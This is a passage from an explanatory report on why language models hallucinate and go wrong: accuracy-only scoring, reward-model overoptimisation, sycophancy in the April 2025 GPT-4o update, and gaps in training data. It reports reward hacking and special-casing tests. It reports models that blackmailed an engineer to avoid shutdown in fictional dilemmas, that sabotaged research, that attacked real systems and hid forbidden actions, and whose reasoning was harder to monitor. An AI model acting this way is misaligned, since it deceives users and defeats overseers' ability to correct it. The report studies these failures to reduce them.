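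These results are now dated, and training models to reason has helped a good deal. In *When a language model is optimized for reasoning*, McCoy, Yao and colleagues (2024) repeated some of the tests on an early version of o1, OpenAI's first reasoning model. It correctly formed acronyms from the second letters of words 99.9% of the time, and from the first letters, a far more common task, 100% of the time. But its accuracy on the cipher still ranged from 47% for the least likely answers to 92% for the most likely. A gap between common and rare tasks also reappeared when the researchers made the tasks harder.

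Familiar text still influences newer models. *The Riddle Riddle* (2026) tested nine of them on plain questions in the format of riddles. The questions contained no trick, but the models reasoned as if they did 49.7% of the time, compared with 82.7% for real riddles. The better a model had memorised a riddle, the more likely it was to solve it and the less likely it was to answer the matching plain question correctly.

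### Why later training leaves the guessing in place

Post-training reduces hallucinations, and it could teach a model to decline to answer when it is unsure, which is called *abstention*. Kalai and colleagues argue that post-training doesn't go far enough because developers judge their models mainly by accuracy. A right answer then scores 1, while a wrong answer and "I don't know" both score 0. A guess at a birthday earns 1/365 of a point on average, so a model scores better by guessing than by abstaining, however unsure it is.

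The team's 2025 paper compares models to students taking an exam with no deduction for wrong answers. If one model always admits when it is unsure and an otherwise identical model guesses instead, the model that guesses will get the higher accuracy score, and a developer who chooses by that score will release it.

The same problem can arise during training. In the reinforcement learning system that Song and colleagues describe, correct answers get a positive weight and all others get zero. An honest "I don't know" would therefore get the same weight as a fabrication, while the model would learn from a lucky guess.

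Kalai and colleagues found that nine of ten widely used tests gave essentially no credit for admitting uncertainty. The tenth, WildBench, uses AI models to grade replies to real users on a ten-point scale. But under its grading instructions, "I don't know" could still score only 3 or 4, while an answer with factual errors could score 5 or 6.

Two OpenAI models show how misleading accuracy can be. SimpleQA is a test of 4,326 short factual questions, such as in which years Antonio López de Santa Anna was vice president. The older model, o4-mini, answered 20.6% of them correctly and 76.8% wrongly. GPT-5-mini answered 16.0% correctly and 20.8% wrongly, and declined to answer the rest. o4-mini scores higher on accuracy, although it made more than three times as many errors.

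Greater accuracy won't entirely remove the incentive to guess. A model with web search can look up many of the facts it failed to learn, but it can't find the answers to some questions, such as the birthday of a person who has never published it. If the model is scored on accuracy, guessing on those questions still earns a higher score on average than admitting it doesn't know.

### Putting a price on wrong answers

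An old remedy is to deduct points for errors. Suppose a correct answer scores 1, an abstention scores 0 and an error costs $L$ points. A model that has a probability $p$ of being right can expect $p-(1-p)L$ from answering. That is more than zero only if

$$p > t = \frac{L}{1+L}$$

With no penalty for wrong answers, the threshold $t$ is zero, so the model should always guess. A penalty of 1 makes guessing worthwhile above 50% confidence, a penalty of 3 above 75%, and a penalty of 9 above 90%. For example, if an assistant is 70% sure that a tariff has no exit fee and a wrong answer loses 3 points, answering scores 0.7 − 0.3 × 3 = −0.2 on average, so it should abstain. At 80%, answering scores 0.8 − 0.2 × 3 = 0.2 on average, so it should answer.

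Kalai and colleagues propose stating the penalty for errors in the question itself, which they call an *open rubric*. The model can then guess when the exam allows it and abstain when errors are heavily penalized. When they told both OpenAI models to make their best guess, GPT-5-mini's accuracy rose to 21.8%, slightly above o4-mini's 20.2%, which shows that its earlier low score had come from abstaining.

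In February 2026 they tried the idea on four leading models of the time, using all the SimpleQA questions. They wanted to know whether the scoring rule would encourage or discourage a developer's use of a simple safeguard. With the safeguard, the model answers each question twice and judges whether the answers agree. If they do, it gives the first one, and otherwise it abstains.

Without a stated scoring rule, the safeguard reduced errors in all four models, but it also reduced accuracy:

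| Model | Right, without safeguard | Right, with safeguard | Wrong, without safeguard | Wrong, with safeguard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 71% | 61% | 28% | 9% |
| GPT-5 | 49% | 42% | 44% | 14% |
| Grok 4 | 49% | 36% | 47% | 15% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 37% | 34% | 30% | 20% |

The error rates were calculated by subtraction from the published scores, so they may be off by a percentage point. A developer who wanted to rank high on accuracy would leave the safeguard out, even though it cut GPT-5's errors by about two-thirds. All four companies have since released newer models, so the table is better evidence of how the safeguard changes behaviour than of how often today's models hallucinate.

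When the rule was stated, the safeguard improved every model's score at every penalty. Under a penalty of 1, for instance, it raised GPT-5's score from 0.18 to 0.30. Stating the rule also helped without the safeguard, raising GPT-5's score under the same penalty from 0.05 to 0.18 and Grok 4's from 0.02 to 0.22.

The result for a penalty of zero is less impressive than it sounds, because the researchers changed the safeguard in that case. The model picked the better of its two answers instead of abstaining, which unsurprisingly didn't lower accuracy.

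Stating the rule wasn't enough to make the models cautious when errors were heavily penalized. Under penalties of 3 and 9, all four scored below zero without the safeguard, so a program that always answered "I don't know" would have beaten them. The experiment shows that open rubrics would give developers a reason to adopt safeguards, but because it involved no training, it doesn't show how much less a model would hallucinate if trained under them. Users also rarely tell a chatbot how serious a mistake would be for them.

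### Is hallucination unavoidable?

Some researchers argue that no change to the data or the tests could end hallucination. Xu, Jain and Kankanhalli (2024), in *Hallucination is Inevitable*, prove this for every *computable* model, meaning one that a computer program could implement. They list all such models of a given type and all possible questions. Then they define the correct answer to the first question as something other than the first model's answer, do the same for the second question and the second model, and so on, so that every model gets at least one question wrong.

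A small change makes every model fail infinitely often. The correct answer to each question must now differ from the answers of all the models up to that place in the list. The tenth model, for example, is then wrong on the tenth question and every later one.

The "correct answers" in this proof are constructed only to contradict the models, and there is no reason to think that birthdays or exit fees behave like that. But there are natural questions that no program can answer in every case. *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (Mohsin, Umer and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of whether a piece of code will ever stop running.

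OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* (2025) argues that hallucinations are not inevitable, because a model can abstain when it is uncertain. Xu and colleagues concede that a model that never answers never hallucinates, and that their main theorem doesn't cover models that can consult an outside source such as a database. Much of the disagreement is about definitions. The formal definition in *Hallucination is Inevitable* counts any output other than the correct one as a hallucination, whereas OpenAI counts only confident false answers.

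However, a system that must never be wrong has to abstain on some questions that have settled answers. Imamura (2026) shows this in *Hallucination, abstention, and computable inseparability*, using statements that can be proved or refuted in a sufficiently rich mathematical theory. No program that always finishes running can answer yes to every provable statement and no to every refutable one. This is a worst-case result, and Imamura notes that it doesn't predict how often real models hallucinate.

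A model can also fail on infinitely many questions and still fail very rarely. For example, a model that was wrong on every question longer than a million words would be wrong on infinitely many questions, but people hardly ever ask questions that long. Suzuki, He and colleagues (2025), in *Hallucinations are inevitable but can be made statistically negligible*, prove that with enough good data and a suitable training method, the probability of a hallucination can be made as small as one likes. They conclude that the hallucinations that cause trouble in practice result from the data or the algorithm, not from the limits of computation.

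That seems right, but developers don't have "enough good data" for facts that appear once or never in training. The practical remedy is for the model to look those facts up or abstain, but models still have trouble judging when to abstain. GPT-5-mini declined to answer 63% of the SimpleQA questions, and 57% of the answers it gave were wrong.

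## What goes wrong when the reward used in training differs from what people want?

A reward used in training, like a test that encourages guessing, can differ from what people want. Nobody can write down everything people want from an answer, so developers train on proxy objectives such as raters' choices, thumbs-up clicks or the results of software tests. These proxies usually match what people want, but training favours whatever scores highest, including answers that people would reject if they knew more about them.

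### How developers turn preferences into a reward

People find it hard to mark answers out of ten in a way that means the same from one day to the next, but they can usually say which of two answers they prefer. Developers therefore show raters two answers to the same request and record each choice. A reward model learns to give every answer a score, $r$, that fits these choices. The usual formula comes from the statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry. It gives the probability that a rater prefers answer A to answer B:

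$$P(A \succ B) = \frac{e^{r(A)}}{e^{r(A)}+e^{r(B)}} = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(r(A)-r(B))}}$$

If A and B have equal scores, the probability that the rater chooses A is 50%. If A scores 1 point more than B, the probability is 73%, and if it scores 2 points more, 88%. The probability depends only on the difference between the scores, so adding 10 to every score would not change it. The loss on each comparison is the negative logarithm of the probability that the reward model assigned to the rater's actual choice. If A leads by 1 point, the loss is 0.31 when the rater chose A and 1.31 when the rater chose B.

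Suppose 100 raters compare two answers about an energy tariff. One is warm and clear but leaves out the exit fee, while the other is duller but mentions it. If 73 raters prefer the warm answer, the reward model learns to score it about 1 point higher. Those raters may not have known about the fee, and the reward model can't detect this from their choices.

Reinforcement learning then adjusts the language model to make the following quantity as large as possible:

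$$\text{average of } r(y) \;-\; \lambda\, D_{\text{KL}}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_0)$$

Here $y$ is an answer from the model being trained, $\pi$, and $\pi_0$ is the starting model. The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, $D_{\text{KL}}$, measures how far $\pi$ has moved from $\pi_0$. To calculate it, one takes answers from $\pi$, divides each answer's probability under $\pi$ by its probability under $\pi_0$, and averages the logarithms of these ratios. The number $\lambda$ sets how strongly training penalizes this divergence. Developers include the penalty because the reward model learned from answers much like the starting model's, so its scores are less trustworthy for other kinds of answers.

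For example, suppose the starting model opens 10% of its answers with a compliment, and the reward model gives those answers 1 extra point. The formula is highest when the trained model opens 23% of its answers with a compliment if $\lambda$ = 1, and 99.96% if $\lambda$ = 0.1. The penalty limits how much the model exploits a quirk of the reward model, but it doesn't remove the quirk.

### Rewards from automatic checks

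When a program checks the model's work, for instance by running tests on its code, a friendly tone doesn't affect the reward, but the tests cover only what someone thought to check.

Suppose a model has to write a function that calculates electricity bills, and the tests cover households that use 2,000, 3,000 and 4,000 kWh. The model could write a function that returns the expected bills for those three inputs and zero for everything else. The function would pass every test and earn the model the full reward. Researchers call this *reward hacking*, which means getting a high reward in a way the designers didn't intend.

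A model is most at risk of learning to cheat when the task is too hard for it. In the training system that Song and colleagues describe, rarer successes get more weight. If 15 honest attempts fail and a sixteenth passes by cheating, the cheating attempt gets a weight of 16, and the model learns only from that attempt on that task. If eight of the honest attempts also succeed, each of the nine successes gets a weight of about 1.8, and the model learns mostly from honest work. Developers can make cheating harder by adding tests or varying the inputs, but a model that finds a hole in the new tests will learn to use that one too.

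### What happens when optimisation goes too far

According to Goodhart's law, a measure stops being a good one once people make it a target. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) measured how quickly this happens to a reward model. Human judgements would have cost too much, so they replaced the raters with a reward model with 6 billion parameters and treated its scores as the truth. This "gold" model judged 100,000 pairs of answers. The team trained smaller "proxy" reward models on 90% of the judgements and kept the rest for testing. Then they optimised a language model against a proxy and checked how the gold score changed.

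They optimised in two ways. One was reinforcement learning, mostly without a penalty for drift. The other was *best-of-n* sampling, in which the language model writes $n$ answers and the proxy picks the one it scores highest. In both cases, the proxy score went on rising while the gold score rose, peaked and fell. If $d$ is the square root of the KL divergence and the starting model's average score is zero, these formulas fit the gold scores well:

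$$R_{\text{best-of-}n} = d(\alpha-\beta d) \qquad\qquad R_{\text{RL}} = d(\alpha-\beta\log d)$$

The constant $\alpha$ describes the early gains, and $\beta$ describes how quickly they turn into losses. For best-of-n sampling, the KL divergence is simply $\log n - (n-1)/n$, which makes it easy to work out an example. With the invented values $\alpha$ = 1 and $\beta$ = 0.4, the results are:

| Answers to choose from ($n$) | Distance from the start ($d$) | Gold score |
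|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 4 | 0.80 | 0.54 |
| 12 | 1.25 | 0.62 |
| 100 | 1.90 | 0.46 |
| 1,000 | 2.43 | 0.07 |
| 10,000 | 2.87 | −0.42 |

Picking the answer with the highest proxy score out of 12 works well here. Picking from 10,000 gives an answer that is worse, on average, than the first one the model wrote. A developer who saw only the proxy scores would think the answers kept improving as the model generated more of them to choose from.

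The team settled on the best-of-n formula after seeing results for up to 1,000 answers, and the formula then predicted the results for up to 60,000.

Part of the problem is ordinary bad luck in measurement. Suppose the proxy score is the true quality of an answer plus a random error, and the two vary independently, follow bell curves and average zero. The expected quality of an answer with proxy score $s$ is then

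$$s \times \frac{\text{variance of quality}}{\text{variance of quality}+\text{variance of error}}$$

A high proxy score partly reflects quality and partly a lucky error. If quality and error have equal variance, an answer that scores 2 points above average is expected to be only 1 point better than average. But this can't explain why the gold score fell, because answers with higher proxy scores would still be better on average, just by less than the difference in scores.

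Gao and colleagues think the fall happened mainly because optimisation pushed the language model towards answers unlike those the proxy reward model had learned from. If longer answers were always better in the training comparisons, for example, the reward model might learn to score longer answers higher without limit, and the language model would then learn to write answers so long that the extra words no longer help. In other experiments, the team had seen models produce very long answers when people would have preferred short ones.

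More comparisons and larger reward models improved the gold scores. With fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, the reward models were hardly better than chance. Collecting fresh comparisons during training should also help. Under some simplifying assumptions, Gao and colleagues calculate that each doubling of the number of collection rounds adds the same amount to the final score. The drift penalty made training stop earlier but didn't improve the gold score at the same distance from the start, although the team warns that this result may depend on their settings.

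These were small models from the GPT-3 family, and another model's scores served as the "truth". Human raters can also be wrong. Gao and colleagues mention a robotic hand that learned from human feedback to look as if it was grasping a ball. A reward model that predicted raters more accurately would not fix that, because the raters did approve of what the hand was doing.

Later work found the same rise and fall in methods that train directly on people's choices, without a separate reward model. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) used GPT-4's judgements as a stand-in for the truth and found that the formula for reinforcement learning fitted these methods well. Correcting for answer length did not solve the problem and may have made it worse. Developers still lack a formula for how much data they need. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*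 (2026) points out that Gao and colleagues varied the number of comparisons but found no explicit law for its effect.

### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

In April 2025, an update to ChatGPT showed how a faulty reward can affect a product with hundreds of millions of users. The new version of GPT-4o, which OpenAI released on 24 and 25 April, was markedly *sycophantic*, meaning it told people what they wanted to hear. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), as well as flattering users, it validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse.

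The update combined several changes that had each looked beneficial on their own, including new ways of using feedback, memory and fresher data. One added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks. OpenAI believes that the changes together weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. It also believes that the click-based reward probably made the sycophancy worse, because users sometimes favour agreeable answers. OpenAI called this an early assessment and gave no figures for how much each change contributed.

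Giving more weight to a useful signal can make training favor flattery, as an invented example shows. Suppose a candid answer earns 1.0 from the main reward and 0.2 from a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, while a flattering answer earns 0.6 and 0.9. If the ratings count for 10% of the total and the main reward for the rest, the candid answer wins by 0.92 to 0.63. If the ratings count for 40%, the flattering answer wins by 0.72 to 0.68, even though nobody decided to reward flattery and both signals still measure the same things.

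OpenAI's tests before the release didn't catch the problem. The model did well on the standard tests of behaviour, but none of the tests OpenAI used to approve releases measured sycophancy. OpenAI also ran an A/B test, which compares the reactions of a small number of users trying the new model with those of other users, and the users who tried it seemed to like it. Those reactions included thumbs-up clicks, the same kind of signal OpenAI had just added to the training, so a model that had learned to get them was likely to do well. Some expert testers said the model "felt" slightly off. OpenAI released it anyway because of the good results with users, and later called that the wrong decision.

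By Sunday 27 April, OpenAI had noticed a problem. Late that night it changed the *system prompt*, the standing instructions the model receives before each conversation, to reduce the harm. On Monday it began restoring the previous version of the model, which took about 24 hours. *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, the company's first account of the episode, blamed the mistake on giving too much weight to short-term feedback. OpenAI said it would give more weight to long-term satisfaction, test for sycophancy before releases, and treat behaviour problems as a reason to hold back a release even when its metrics are good.

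Long-term satisfaction is a better target, since a person may be pleased with a flattering answer today and regret it next month. But it takes longer to measure, and it is still a proxy for what people want. A customer who never finds out about a cheaper tariff may stay satisfied for years.

### What flattering answers do to people

*Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2026) compared 11 AI models with human advisers and found that the models endorsed users' actions 49% more often than the humans did. When given posts from an online forum whose members had judged the poster to be in the wrong, the models took the poster's side 51% of the time.

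In the most realistic of three experiments, 800 people discussed a real conflict from their own lives with a chatbot. Half talked to a sycophantic chatbot, about as approving as leading commercial models, and the other half to a less approving one. Those who talked to the sycophantic chatbot rated themselves 25% more "in the right" and were 10% less willing to apologise or otherwise repair the relationship. They also trusted the chatbot more and were more inclined to use it again. In the other two experiments, people read a ready-made reply to an imagined conflict. Neither a more neutral tone nor knowing that the reply came from an AI system significantly reduced the effect.

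*Invisible Saboteurs* (2025) found a similar drawback in problem-solving. More of novices' wrong beliefs became neutral or correct after they worked with a less sycophantic chatbot than after they worked with a highly sycophantic one.

These comparisons show that a flattering adviser is worse than a candid one, but not whether it is worse than no adviser. *AI Sycophancy and Decisions* (Conlon and Schwardmann, 2026) tested that with 1,500 people and 30 kinds of decision, such as how to invest money or how much to give away. Participants first said which way they were leaning. Some then talked to an ordinary chatbot, some to one instructed to be more sycophantic, and some to no chatbot.

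The ordinary chatbot was sycophantic, giving 63% more arguments for the user's initial leaning than against it. Yet the gap between people who leaned in opposite directions narrowed by 0.22 standard deviations compared with people who had no chatbot. It would have widened if people had simply absorbed the chatbot's arguments. Of 249 researchers whom the economists asked for a prediction, 82% had expected it to widen. The chatbot also made people somewhat more accurate on questions with a right answer. Conlon and Schwardmann suggest that people learn useful facts from the chatbot and make some allowance for its flattery.

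The more sycophantic version narrowed the gap less, although people were no further apart than with no chatbot at all. Users also found this version less useful and less enjoyable, which makes it less likely that companies competing for users will make their models more and more flattering. But users in the experiment by Cheng and colleagues preferred a chatbot with today's usual level of flattery to a more candid one. Together, the two results suggest that users want a limited amount of flattery, but more than is good for their judgement. A developer who trains on thumbs-up clicks should expect a model that flatters at least that much, and the April 2025 update shows that the training can produce more flattery than users want.

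### Does cheating in training lead to other misbehaviour?

A model that special-cases a few software tests is a nuisance to the programmer. It would be more serious if learning to cheat on tests also made a model less honest elsewhere, such as when it tells a customer what it has bought.

Researchers have trained models on one narrow kind of misbehaviour, such as writing insecure code, and found that the models then gave harmful advice or deceived people in unrelated conversations. Anthropic reported in 2025 that reward hacking in its own production training environments could have a similar effect. Golechha, Black and Bloom (2026) followed this up at the UK AI Security Institute in *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL*. They found that misbehaviour also spread to some extent in training that wasn't Anthropic's, but the effect should not be treated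 as automatic.

Recent models have also misbehaved outside the laboratory. Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, writes that Claude and other AI systems have attacked real people's computer systems and tried to cover up forbidden actions. When Anthropic investigated cybersecurity incidents involving its models in 2026, it couldn't find a single root cause, so the incidents shouldn't all be attributed to reward hacking. Its audits before release had not revealed how severe the problem was. One symptom, which the company calls biased reasoning, had become less common in successive models. Anthropic suspects this is because it changed its training environments, but it also says that reducing reward hacking is getting harder.

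Anthropic has since added a test to its audits in which the model must find a hidden piece of text as part of a hacking exercise. The set-up contains a deliberate mistake, so no permitted method will work. An honest model reports that it can't finish the task, but one that aims only to succeed will look for a method that isn't permitted. A shopping agent faces a similar choice when a customer asks for a flight under £100 and none exists.

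Developers have often detected cheating by reading the reasoning a model writes before it answers, but this method is becoming less dependable. Lindsey reports that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing down its reasoning. He also reports that OpenAI found GPT-6 Astra's written reasoning harder to monitor than that of its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. His team is therefore working on ways to inspect what happens inside the model.

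Bad behaviour may have causes other than a faulty reward. In tests by Anthropic's researchers, some models placed in fictional dilemmas blackmailed an engineer to avoid being shut down. In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) considered whether training had accidentally rewarded such conduct. They concluded that the main cause was too little training in how to behave as an agent, since nearly all of Claude 4's training in good behaviour had consisted of chats without tools. In an unfamiliar situation, the model fell back on what it had learned in pretraining, which included a lot of science fiction about evil machines. As evidence, they report that reinforcement learning improved the behaviour even in a model without any of their new remedies, which would be surprising if the rewards had caused the problem.

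The gap matters for consumer agents, which use tools all the time. The researchers narrowed the gap by adding more varied instructions and descriptions of tools, which the model never needed, to their existing chat exercises. Behaviour in the fictional dilemmas then improved faster during training.

### Can developers write down what they want?

Instead of relying on raters and clicks alone, developers now publish long descriptions of how their models should behave, such as OpenAI's Model Spec and Anthropic's constitution. These documents are easier to inspect and criticise than a reward model's parameters. But developers still have to turn the text into training data and rewards, and the model's behaviour depends on how they do that. The Model Spec already discouraged sycophancy in April 2025, when OpenAI was training GPT-4o with rewards that encouraged flattery.

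Kutasov and colleagues compared several ways of getting Claude Sonnet 4 to behave well in fictional dilemmas. They measured how often the model blackmailed someone, sabotaged research or framed someone for a crime, which it did 22% of the time on average.

The researchers first trained the model on about 10,000 similar dilemmas in which an AI system had behaved properly. This reduced the rate of improper behavior only to 15%. When they instead selected the examples with the preference model that Anthropic used for reinforcement learning, the result was even worse. They think the preference model was also poor at recognizing proper conduct in such situations, which would make it a poor guide for selecting examples.

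Next, they used examples in which the AI system also explained its values and why it was refusing. With the best of these, the rate fell to about 3%, and with nearly three times as much data, it fell to about 1%. The examples showed the same good conduct as before, so the explanations must have made the difference.

The most efficient data was very different from the test. It consisted of conversations in which a user had an ethical problem and the AI system gave advice in line with the constitution. About 3 million tokens of these conversations worked as well as 85 million tokens of the dilemmas. The quality of the answers was crucial. Claude had checked each answer against the relevant part of the constitution and rewritten it, and without that step the model misbehaved 19% of the time.

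In a separate test, training models on documents about the constitution and on stories about AI systems that behave admirably cut the rate of blackmail from 65% to 19%. The improvement lasted through later reinforcement learning, whose rewards could have undone it.

A low rate of misbehavior on a test may show only that the developer trained the model on similar cases. Claude Sonnet 4.5, which Anthropic had trained on cases like the test, hardly ever resorted to blackmail. But in situations far from its training, it misbehaved much more often than Claude Opus 4.5, which had learned from the broader material. Kutasov and colleagues also don't claim that their methods would stop a model from learning to hack rewards in an environment that encourages it. Developers still have to fix the rewards to prevent that.

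A written objective can also have gaps and conflicts. OpenAI wants ChatGPT to be useful, supportive and respectful, but acknowledges that each of these qualities can have unintended side effects. If a user is proud of a bad investment plan, the supportive answer differs from the honest one, and whoever writes the training examples has to choose between them.

Examples alone can leave the reason for a decision unclear. Suppose that in every example an assistant recommends a £900 tariff over a £980 one that comes with a gift. A model could learn from this to save people money or to avoid gifts, and the difference appears only when the cheaper tariff is the one with the gift. *Model Spec Midtraining* (Li, Wichers and colleagues, 2026) demonstrates this ambiguity with models trained on documents about a written specification before the usual training on examples. Two models given identical examples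 could then adopt different values, depending on which specification their documents described. This helps a developer who has a clear specification, but a mistake or ambiguity in the documents may also affect how the model interprets everything that comes after them.

A model that knows the document well may still not fully apply it to itself. After the training, Kutasov and colleagues asked the models what Claude thinks and what "you" think, and the answers differed. The gap remained even in Claude Opus 4.5.

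Researchers disagree about how far such training carries over to new situations. Lindsey thought in December 2026 that it often generalises poorly, and that attempts to shape Claude's character have often changed its behaviour only in narrow contexts. Chen, Wen and Kirchner are more optimistic in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures* (2026). They had AI agents develop training methods against ten known failures, including sycophancy and deception. The best methods also worked on tests that the agents hadn't used, in long conversations, and on models up to 4.7 times larger. These methods beat those of 28 experienced researchers who had up to eight hours each.

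The two views are compatible because all ten failures already had public tests, so the agents could try a method, see whether the score improved and try again. Nobody could have done that with the failures that Anthropic's audits missed. Similarly, in April 2025, OpenAI's staff had been discussing the risk of sycophancy in GPT-4o for some time, but they had no test for it that could have stopped the release.

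## How do training data decide what a system gets right?

The tariff assistant gave bad advice when its records left out households that use most of their power at night, even though its objective was well chosen. Training data determine which cases a model trains on, how often each one appears and which answer counts as correct.

### Rare cases

Because training minimises the average loss, a fact that appears in 10,000 documents counts about a thousand times as much as one that appears in ten. *Long-Tail Knowledge in Large Language Models* (Badhe, Shah and Kathrotia, 2026) reports that knowledge is spread very unevenly across web text and that most of it appears rarely.

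In *Large Language Models Struggle to Learn Long-Tail Knowledge*, Kandpal, Deng and colleagues (2022) counted how many training documents mentioned both the subject and the answer of a quiz question, such as Dante and Florence. BLOOM-176B, a large open model of the time, got about 25% of questions right when there were around ten such documents and more than 55% when there were around 10,000.

Questions about rare facts might simply be harder, but people who had the background text in front of them did best on the questions with the fewest documents. The team also ran a more direct test. They trained a model with 4.8 billion parameters, then trained it again without the documents relevant to a sample of questions. Accuracy dropped a lot on questions that had originally had many documents. It hardly changed on questions that had had few, because both models did badly on those. (The deletions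 removed about 30% of the data, so the second model also trained for less time, which may explain a little of the drop.)

The strongest models now store most of these facts but can't always retrieve them. In *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?*, Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues (2026) tested 13 models on 2,150 facts from Wikipedia. They counted a fact as stored if the model could supply it after reading the passage that led up to it, and as recalled if the model could answer four ordinary questions about it. Gemini 3 Pro stored 99.5% of the facts from popular pages and 94.5% of those from rarely visited ones. Without reasoning first, it recalled 84.6% of the popular facts it had stored, but only 63.3% of the rare ones. Reasoning raised these figures to about 96% and 83%.

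Testing a system on facts from Wikipedia is favourable to it, because developers are likely to include Wikipedia in their training data. By contrast, a small energy supplier's exit fee may appear on only one web page, or on none that the developer collected.

When a subject is rare, a model may make false statements about it or leave facts out. In *The Chronicles of RiDiC* (2026), GPT-5's long answers scored 0.74 to 0.88 for factual accuracy on well-known subjects and 0.50 to 0.63 on obscure ones. *Beyond Questions* (2026) found a different pattern in the newer GPT-5.4. The model produced 39% of the known facts about the most popular subjects and 24% of those about the least popular, but the share of its statements that were correct barely changed, at 79% and 76%. A shopper would probably prefer missing facts to false ones, but an agent that leaves out an exit fee can still cost its user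 money.

### Old data

Until the end of 2024, German tenants who wanted to object to the termination of their lease had to send a signed letter. Since 1 January 2025, an email has been enough. A tenant who asks a model trained before the change will get the answer that her email is invalid, and nothing in the model's parameters indicates that the law has changed.

Prior, Schultz and Grabmair (2026), in *Asking For An Old Friend*, used this case and others like it to build a test of 312 questions about German law. Models that had to answer from memory did very badly on changes made after their training data ended. They also made the opposite mistake, applying current law to events governed by an older version. A model could make the same mistake with a consumer who disputes a bill from 2023, giving her current prices and rules when she needs those of 2023.

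Collecting more recent training data only partly prevents outdated answers. Suppose 95 of every 100 pages about a rule were written before it changed, and nothing in the text shows how old each page is. The pretraining loss is then lowest when the model gives the old rule a probability of 95%.

*Stale-Document Poisoning* (Ahmed, Galke Poech and Röttger, 2026) found signs of this in medicine, where official bodies sometimes withdraw or reverse their recommendations. All 12 models in the study did almost perfectly on reversals from years before their training. On recent ones, accuracy fell to 87% for Claude Opus 4.5 and 76% for GPT-4o, though the recent questions may also have been somewhat harder.

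### Groups, places and languages

Training a system to minimise its average loss favours the most common cases in the data. Suppose an assistant must predict a home's annual electricity use, but its data don't record how the home is heated. Of 1,000 homes, 950 have gas heating and use 3,000 kWh each, and 50 have electric heating and use 8,000 kWh each. With squared error as the loss, the best single prediction is the average, 3,250 kWh. That is 250 kWh too high for the homes with gas heating and 4,750 kWh too low for those with electric heating.

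If the data recorded the type of heating, the assistant could learn a separate figure for each group. It would still have only 50 homes with electric heating to learn from, so its estimates for that group would be less certain.

Training data can also lead a model to associate groups with good or bad qualities. *Global is Good, Local is Bad?* (2024) found that GPT-4o and Llama 3 8B tended to pair local brands with negative descriptions and global brands with positive ones. The pattern remained when the researchers replaced the brand names with the words "local brand" and "global brand", so a shortage of text about particular local companies can't be the whole explanation.

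Imbalances in training data don't always produce a measurable gap in accuracy. *The Chronicles of RiDiC* found no clear pattern by region once it had separated well-known subjects from obscure ones. GPT-5's gap between well-known and obscure subjects was much smaller in Chinese than in English. A developer therefore has to measure each group and language separately, since the overall average is a poor guide to any of them.

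### Use that differs from training

A *distribution shift* occurs when the cases a system meets in use differ from those in its training data. The simplest kind is a change in proportions. If groups 1 and 2 make up shares $w_1$ and $w_2$ of the cases, and the system's error rates for them are $e_1$ and $e_2$, its overall error rate is

$$e = w_1e_1 + w_2e_2$$

Suppose an energy supplier's assistant recommends the wrong tariff to 2% of homes with gas heating and 30% of homes with electric heating. On data where 95% of homes have gas heating, its overall error rate is 0.95 × 2% + 0.05 × 30% = 3.4%. If the supplier then offers the assistant in a region where half the homes have electric heating, the error rate rises to 16% because the mix of homes is different. A test on the original data would still give 3.4%.

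The correct answers can also change while the questions stay the same, as happened with the German tenancy rule, or users may ask for familiar information in an unfamiliar way. Calderon and colleagues compared questions that follow the order of the original text with questions that reverse it. If an article says that Oasis played their first gig at the Boardwalk club, the direct question is where Oasis first played, and the reverse question is which band first played there. GPT-5 recalled 82.9% of the facts it had stored when asked directly and 74% when asked in reverse.

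Reverse questions were no harder when the models could pick from a list of answers, so the models had learned the connection but had trouble producing the answer themselves. When GPT-5 reasoned before answering, its gap shrank from 9 percentage points to 2. Shoppers often ask reverse questions, listing features to find a product's name, whereas a product page gives the name first.

### When several models fit the same data

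Several models can fit the same training data equally well and then behave differently in use. D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020) called this problem *underspecification* in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*. The examples that could teach an assistant either to save people money or to avoid gifts had this problem.

Suppose an assistant has to recognise contracts with an exit fee using two features. The first, $x_1$, is 1 if the small print contains a termination charge, and the second, $x_2$, is 1 if the tariff has "Fix" in its name. Otherwise they are 0. The assistant calculates the score $ax_1+bx_2$, which should be 1 for contracts with a fee and 0 for the rest. In the training data, every contract with a fee has "Fix" in its name and no other contract does. The two features are therefore equal for every training contract, and any values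 of $a$ and $b$ that add up to 1 give a perfect fit.

| $a$ (small print) | $b$ (name) | Training loss | Fee, but no "Fix" in the name | "Fix" in the name, but no fee |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 (right) | 0 (right) |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 (unsure) | 0.5 (unsure) |
| 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 (wrong) | 1 (wrong) |

The assistant in the last row has learned a *shortcut*, a feature that correlates with the right answer in the data but has no necessary connection to it. A test on contracts from the same supplier can't distinguish the three assistants. Which one the developer gets depends on the starting values. If $a$ and $b$ both start at zero, ordinary training raises them equally until each reaches 0.5.

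One contract with a fee and no "Fix" in its name would single out the first assistant, because only that assistant fits both this contract and the others. But if there is only one such contract among 100,000, the last assistant still has an average loss of just 0.00001, so training provides only a weak signal to correct it. Developers can gain more from a few examples chosen to distinguish such assistants than from thousands more that all of them fit.

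### Why well-known brands come first

A brand's name can act as a similar shortcut. Well-known brands appear often in training text, and a model may learn to recommend these brands whether or not their products suit the shopper.

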